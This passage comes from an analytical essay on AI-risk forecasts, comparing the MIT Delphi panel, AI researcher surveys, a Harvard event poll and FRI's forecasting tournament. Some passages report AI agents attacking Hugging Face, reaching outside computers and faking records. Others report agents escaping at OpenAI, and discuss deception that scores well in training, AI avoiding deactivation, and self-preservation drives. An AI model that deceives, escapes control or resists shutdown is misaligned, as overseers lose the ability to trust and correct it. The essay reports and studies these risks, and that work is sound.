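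Belrose and Pope's argument about gradient descent is different because it would apply even to a developer who never thought about safety. They argue that training would remove a hostile plan because the plan was useless. This is the most direct challenge to the conditional reading, but the argument fails once deception earns a higher score, and only people who check the work carefully can prevent that.

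Researchers also disagree about whether today's methods will be enough. Garriga-Alonso thinks they probably will. Leike thinks alignment is solvable but that superhuman systems will need methods nobody has yet, and Hubinger wants far more work on the hard problems before they arrive. All three have seen the same well-behaved models, but only models whose work people can still check.

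## How much the forecasts depend on the care taken

No large survey has asked published AI researchers how likely a bad outcome would be if nobody took special care. The closest evidence is a study by MIT and the University of Queensland that asked specialists in AI risk for estimates at two levels of care. They thought affordable safeguards would remove roughly 30% to 60% of the chance of catastrophe, depending on the kind of risk. Even without those safeguards, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was no more than 21.5% for any single kind of risk.

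Most of the published AI researchers surveyed want more safety research, but only about a third would prefer AI to develop more slowly.

### How the MIT panel made its estimates

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, covers 24 risks, from unfair discrimination to AI-designed weapons. It used the Delphi method, which let its 272 experts from 37 countries learn from one another's reasoning without meeting.

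In September 2025 each expert gave estimates and could add written reasons. In October the team showed everyone charts of the panel's answers and the written reasons, without names so that nobody would defer to a famous colleague. The experts could then change their estimates, and could do so again in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. This process can clear up misunderstandings, but it doesn't force people to agree, and the panel still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

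Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100% among five levels of harm it might cause by September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy.

That is far milder than extinction. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so a cyberattack that cost as much and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial of the survey, partly because some of the harms already cost more than that each year.

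The experts did all this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new safeguards against AI's risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

### How much risk the safeguards would remove

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% average chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 were still at 5% or more. These are the estimates for seven of them:

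| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |

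The last column is the fall in probability divided by the original probability. For dangerous capabilities, it is (21.5 − 12) / 21.5 = 0.44. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The fifth risk that stayed above 10% was inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception and hacking that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. The experts thought mitigation would reduce the risk from competitive dynamics the most. This makes sense because the scenario assumes that organisations and governments generally make an effort, so a careful company would have less reason to fear a careless rival. The experts expected mitigation to reduce environmental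 harm the least, and one panellist pointed out that large models and data centres will go on using energy.

The row for misaligned AI is the most relevant to whether AI will go badly unless someone carefully directs it. The experts thought more care would nearly halve the risk of a catastrophe, but even without it they put the risk at about 17%, so they were far from expecting one.

That figure is probably too low to represent the default outcome, because business as usual includes the safety teams, tests and laws that already existed in 2025. Without those, the risk would presumably be higher. Pragmatic mitigations would probably exclude a measure as drastic as a long pause, so they aren't the most careful option. The difference between no care and great care is therefore likely larger than the table shows.

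The five-year limit also keeps the numbers down, especially for experts who think the most dangerous systems are further off.

The estimates predictably fell for all 24 risks, since each expert answered for both scenarios and giving the same answer twice would have implied that the safeguards were useless. The size of the fall is more informative, but the experts had to decide what "pragmatic" included. The team kept the description short because it worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would influence the answers. It accepts that experts may have imagined different policies, such as voluntary audits or a law requiring developers to get a licence.

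The experts disagreed widely in their written comments on misaligned AI. One thought that current approaches would reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount". Another rejected the premise that AI systems have goals of their own, and thought any harm would come from human values that people had built into them.

### Did the panel expect some kind of catastrophe?

A reader who sees 18 risks of 10% or more may conclude that at least one catastrophe is almost certain. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be:

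1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But the risks aren't independent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) advises against combining them into a single figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. A virus designed with AI's help, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the same few events accounted for most of the risk in every category, the overall chance might be only a little above 21.5%. The team didn't ask for an overall figure, so the study doesn't show whether the panel thought a catastrophe of some kind was more likely than not.

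The percentages are also means, so a few very worried experts can raise them. Some of these estimates are quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so it's not clear that this risk belongs among the 18. The team warns that small changes to its definition of catastrophe could move individual risks across the 10% line.

Still, the results strongly support the serious-risk reading, at least for this panel. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that most established risk-management frameworks would treat it as intolerable. But these specialists were hardly a neutral sample, since some nominated themselves and they rated the risks they had chosen to specialise in.

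The study also does not estimate how likely the safeguards are, which is P(care) in the formula for overall probability. The panel gave most of the responsibility for providing them to governments and developers of general-purpose AI, and little to the public, which it considered far more vulnerable. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that competition gives companies and governments "limited incentives to slow down or invest sufficiently in safety". If he is right, business as usual is the more likely scenario, but this is his own view rather than a finding of the study.

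### Agreement that there is a problem

Grace's surveys of published AI researchers have never included two scenarios like these, but they have included a question about the argument behind much of the worry. In 2016, 70% of the researchers broadly agreed with Stuart Russell's argument that a machine may sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out.

In the same survey, only half of the respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. If the people who answered the two questions were alike, at least a fifth of researchers agreed with Russell and still put that chance below 5% (70% + 50% − 100% = 20%). So the agreement with Russell doesn't prove that most researchers expect AI to go badly unless people direct it carefully.

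A researcher can believe both that a badly specified objective is dangerous and that developers will notice and correct it. The 2016 survey answers don't show how likely researchers think AI is to go wrong without special care.

### Safety research and the pace of development

Support for more safety research has grown a great deal since 2016, but the growth doesn't match changes in the estimated risk:

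| Survey | Want more safety research | Median chance of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 48% | 5% |
| 2023 | 70% | 5% |
| 2024 | 72% | 10% |

Between 2016 and 2023, support for safety research rose by 22 percentage points while the median risk estimate stayed the same. The median then doubled in 2024, and support barely changed. The later surveys included researchers from more conferences, but that probably doesn't explain the rise in support, because Grace and colleagues found that those from the added conferences held similar opinions to the rest.

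One possible explanation is that researchers came to see safety work as more urgent or more practical without changing their view of how the future would probably turn out. By 2023 they expected HLMI much sooner than they had in 2016, and they had language models to study. Whatever the reason, a researcher's overall estimate of the risk is a poor guide to how much care she wants, and vice versa.

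Researchers are much more divided about speed. In 2024 the survey asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who chose a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%.

72% of respondents favoured more safety research, and 34% favoured a slower pace. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% wanted more research but not a slower pace, which is more than half of those who wanted more research.

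Slowing AI development and spending more on safety research can be alternatives. Suppose researchers need ten more years to learn to make a certain kind of system safe, and developers will be able to build it in eight. Slowing development by two years would give the researchers enough time. So would spending more on their work, if that cut the ten years to seven. A researcher who prefers more spending may be just as worried as one who prefers a slowdown, but unwilling to delay new medicines or other benefits. Some safety research also needs capable models, which is another reason to want progress to continue.

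The 34% who want a slower pace can't be used to estimate how many researchers expect disaster without careful direction. Some who expect it will prefer research over delay, and some who don't may want a slower pace because they worry about jobs or misinformation.

### A conditional question put to a Harvard audience

A more direct question could look like the one in the Harvard survey from March 2026, which added the word "unimpeded" to the question about extinction or disempowerment. The full condition was "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention."

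*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports survey answers from the 89 people, out of about 180 attendees, who responded both before and after the event. The event began with a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares on the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections to his argument. Soares and Kestin also wrote the report.

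The mean estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Under this condition, the typical audience member left thinking that disaster was more likely than not. Most researchers would have to share that view for the claim to be true on its conditional reading.

However, this audience can't represent AI researchers. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers, and those eight could have worked in any subject.

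The audience had also chosen to come, and they were unusually worried about AI. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the words of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. This question didn't include the "unimpeded" condition, so that can't explain the difference. Much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend, though opinion may also have shifted between the polls.

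The condition wouldn't quite match the claim even if a random sample of AI researchers had given the same answers. It rules out interference from outside the companies but not care by the companies themselves. A respondent who trusts developers to test their models thoroughly and delay the dangerous ones could give a low answer even if she thought careless development would be disastrous.

The survey also shows that such estimates can change easily. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine gave a higher answer after the event and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who rated their familiarity with the arguments as "expert level", none gave a higher answer and two gave a lower one, though ten people are too few to establish a pattern. A questionnaire that explained the dangers of careless development at length could affect its own results in the same way, so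 the explanation should be short and neutral.

### A question that would test the claim

Grace's team could test the claim by adding something like this to its next survey:

1. What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, by 2100?

*In the remaining questions, "special care" means safety work that a developer could skip and still sell its product. Examples are research on the risks of future systems and delaying a system that fails a safety test. Fixing faults that customers would notice does not count.*

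2. Suppose that no leading developer takes special care from now on, and no government requires it. What would the probability be?
3. Suppose that some leading developers take special care and others do not. What would it be?
4. Suppose that all leading developers take special care. What would it be?
5. How likely is each of these three situations? Your answers should add up to 100%.

Under the definition, ordinary development includes any safety that customers demand, so an optimist and a pessimist would at least be estimating the same thing. The overall question comes first so that the three situations can't influence the answer.

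The answers would also show whether each researcher's beliefs fit together. Suppose she gives the three situations probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, and puts the risk in them at 40%, 9% and 2%. Her overall risk should be:

(0.10 × 40%) + (0.60 × 9%) + (0.30 × 2%) = 10%

Her answers would be consistent if she had answered 10% to the first question, but an answer of 2% would mean she probably hadn't thought about careless development until the survey mentioned it.

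People who see all three situations may feel they should give three different answers, as the MIT panel may have felt it should give different answers for its two. The team could check for this by showing half of the respondents only one situation, chosen at random, and comparing their answers with those of the half who see all three.

The second question tests the claim directly. The claim would be right if more than half of the researchers gave a probability above 50%. If the median were 20%, most researchers would think disaster unlikely even without special care, though they might still think that care would greatly reduce the risk. The fifth question would test whether researchers believe carelessness is the easier path, since those who do should give the first situation a high probability.

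## Why experts and forecasters disagree

Safety leaders who met in February 2026 typically put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century at 25%. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament typically put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 0.38%. Part of the gap exists because the questions were different. Much of the rest seems to come from who joins each group, and from different beliefs about how soon AI will become powerful, what goals it will have and how well people will respond. Two months of organised debate barely changed those beliefs.

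### What each group estimated

The safety leaders were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers surveyed them beforehand, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The mean answer was 34%, well above the median, partly because nine people gave at least 70%.

The 2022 figure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts and superforecasters for forecasts and rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the results for AI. In spring 2026 FRI asked a newer panel about mass deaths, according to *Bloomberg*, insider.gr's Greek report on an article by the news agency Bloomberg. In November the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and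 experts about the years before 2050, according to *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a report by the Swedish news site Omni.

| Group | Outcome | Before | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
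| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | 2100 | 2.13% |
| FRI panel's experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| FRI panel's superforecasters, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | 2100 | 2.4% |
| Nordic researchers and experts, 2026 | Extinction or a comparable loss of control, caused by AI | 2050 | None reported |

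The safety leaders' 25% isn't comparable with any other figure in the table. The organisers didn't mention AI in the question, so respondents could include nuclear war, as well as futures in which people survive but are disempowered. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10%. The 10% median among published researchers in 2024 isn't comparable with the other figures either, because that question had no time limit.

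Among experts and superforecasters who answered the same question, the experts' median estimate in 2022 was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and nearly six times for a catastrophe. By 2026 it was only about twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe. The experts' median had fallen from 12% to 5%, while the superforecasters' had barely changed. This doesn't show that experts became less worried, because FRI recruited a different panel in 2026.

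All these figures are overall probabilities. When FRI asked its 2026 panel to assume rapid AI progress, both groups' estimates roughly doubled. If the 2100 figures also doubled, the typical expert would put the chance of a catastrophe at about 10%. Rapid progress leaves less time for care, though it isn't the same as carelessness, and the forecasters agreed that slower progress would give society a better chance to adapt.

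Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the most pessimistic answers in the Nordic survey, 60% to 80%. Other respondents thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group declined to give an estimate because they thought too little was known. Any median would leave this group out, although they may best appreciate how uncertain the subject is.

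### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Worried researchers sometimes suspect that sceptics haven't studied the case for concern. Field (2025) looked for evidence of this by surveying 111 people with machine learning experience for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

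Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and wanted AGI to come later or not at all. Of all respondents, 37% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, and 51% expected them to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

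Many respondents didn't know the basic concepts of AI safety:

| Concept | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence (different goals leading to the same instrumental goals) | 21% |

According to Field's abstract, only 21% had *heard of* instrumental convergence. The detailed results contradict this, since 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it.

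Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Familiarity also may not be what causes the worry, since worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, and safety researchers learn its vocabulary at work. A sceptic could argue that worry comes from knowing too little, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

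Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. The texts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got beyond this stage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

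In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100 = 20), so the 77% includes people who think the danger is exaggerated but deserves attention. The 77% figure is evidence that respondents take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show what they expected to happen without special care.

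### Who joins each group

Specialists can be far more worried than their profession as a whole even if they learned nothing alarming from their work. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 researchers put the risk at 30%, and the other 9,000 put it at 2%. If 20% of the worried researchers and 1% of the others go to work on safety, there will be 290 safety specialists, of whom 200 (69%) are worried. The specialists' median estimate will be 30%, compared with 2% for the whole profession.

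The summit is an extreme case because its participants were the leaders of a field that exists to prevent such disasters. Critics also complained that the guest list was skewed towards one school of thought within that field.

This kind of selection can't explain all of the concern among published researchers, since few of them are safety specialists and about half of those surveyed in 2024 saw at least a 10% risk.

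Superforecasters were selected differently, mostly for their accuracy on political questions that resolved within two years. In one large competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Most things don't change dramatically in that time, so such contests may favour people who are slow to predict upheaval. That habit could make them less accurate on a question about the next 75 years, though it could also make them less likely to believe exciting predictions that turn out to be false.

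People may also influence their colleagues. The three most pessimistic Nordic answers came from professors of the same subject at the same university. That could be a coincidence, but if they discussed the problem together, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion separately.

### Eight weeks of debate

If the two sides disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, a long debate should have brought them together. In April and May 2023, FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants for such a debate. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned participants were safety researchers or generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

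The two sides argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both sides estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Permanent disempowerment didn't count unless it came with such a collapse.

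| Side | Starting median | Final median | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even the small shift in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a coordinated slowdown seemed more likely than before. In the formula for overall probability, that person had raised P(care) and may not have changed their view of what would happen without care.

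Rosenberg and colleagues think misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement, because each side could describe the other's best arguments well. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned side left out its argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

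Both sides can do the arithmetic correctly and still reach very different estimates, because they can disagree about whether extinction requires several failures or survival requires several successes. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3% (0.5⁵). If survival requires five independent successes, each with a 90% chance, the probability of extinction is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

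### What they disagreed about

Both sides put the chance of AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve slowly, and that people might choose not to deploy a powerful system widely. They gave that last possibility a 20% chance, compared with 4% on the concerned side.

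Timing matters so much that most of the gap disappears over a thousand years. FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

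The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. Nobody has a good record of forecasting over a thousand years, so the figures are most useful as a sign that many sceptics disagree more with the predicted timing of the danger than with the claim that it exists. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The sides disagreed most about the technical argument that capable systems will tend to acquire dangerous goals. Their median probabilities of an AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For extinction caused by people misusing AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, about a 17-fold difference.

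Sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, but this explains only part of the gap. When FRI asked about the chance of AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, about ten times their estimate for an existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's median was 32%.

The remaining disagreement was about society's response, with sceptics expecting better safeguards than the concerned side did. FRI also asked both sides to suppose that governments would enforce an international pause in AI research of at least six months by 2030. The concerned side's median forecast was 9% with the pause and about 22% without it, while the sceptics' was 0.09% and 0.10%, respectively.

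Governments would probably agree to a pause only if the world already took the danger seriously, so the difference between the answers with and without a pause doesn't measure what the pause itself would achieve. "No pause" also allows for a lot of other safety work. Still, the typical concerned participant, chosen for being worried, thought catastrophe by 2100 was unlikely even without a pause.

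Underlying these disagreements were different starting points. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned side started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. The concerned side also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of FRI's summary thought they had little choice, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests it is weak. That is a fair reason for caution, but it counts for less if those people's skill doesn't extend to unprecedented events.

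### Who has forecast AI better?

Both experts and superforecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the AI benchmark results that occurred. This is a secondary source, but the figure is consistent with the Olympiad forecasts.

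The experts' forecast about the mathematics Olympiad was less wrong, which counts in their favour, and faster progress weakens the sceptics' case for a slow timetable. But this doesn't show who is right about harm. The sceptics already expected very capable AI this century. Whether such AI harms people also depends on its goals and on how well people control it, and a mathematics medal isn't evidence about either.

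The debaters seem to have agreed. FRI asked how their estimates would change if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned side's would be slightly lower if it did (20%) than if it didn't (24%).

The sceptics may prove better at forecasting policy. They gave a 10% chance that the US government would, by 2030, require developers to test AI systems before deployment, while the concerned side gave 80%. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so the sceptics' forecast looked better at that point, with more than three years left. If they are right, that would hardly be reassuring, because the government would have done less than the concerned side expected.

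### What would change their minds

FRI asked the debaters to find *cruxes*, events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. These were some of the most important, with each side's median estimate of existential catastrophe if the event happened:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory | 25% | 1% |
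| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | 30% | 0.2% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side agree that there is a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.1% |

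Whether METR would make this finding was the best crux for bringing the sides together, but learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. For one typical pair, the gap was 22.7 percentage points. If METR made the finding, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If METR didn't, it would shrink to about 19 points. The expected narrowing therefore came mainly from the chance that years would pass without AI showing these abilities.

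No evaluator appears to have made that finding by late 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access to outside computers and faked some records, which fits part of the description. But in June METR still thought that GPT-5.6 Sol's limited ability was an important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. The phrase "avoid deactivation" is also vague, since it could mean running spare copies or breaking into a secure data centre to hide, which is much harder.

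Superforecasters were also below the 5% threshold. According to the insider.gr report, their 2026 median for the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people by 2100 was 2.4%, and extinction can't be more likely than that. They answered before the attack on Hugging Face, so a later survey could find something different.

OpenAI's reaction to its agents' escapes came closest to meeting a condition on the list. The company paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but neither step clearly counts as disabling or destroying a system because it sought power. Even if a judge decided that the condition was met, the sceptics' median would rise only to 0.2%. Two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would raise it to 1.3%, but nothing like that has happened.

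The good news that the concerned side hoped for hasn't arrived. Two of the five alignment researchers on its list, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, were still warning of disaster in 2026. If neither has halved his estimate of the risk, the other three (Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would all have to halve theirs for the good news to arrive. There is also no theoretical solution that worried experts broadly accept.

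Each side would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds, which meant superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned side. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question said that a large fall in alignment researchers' estimates wouldn't change their own at all. One explained that if the researchers' reasoning was unconvincing now, a change in their views might not be a reason to update either.
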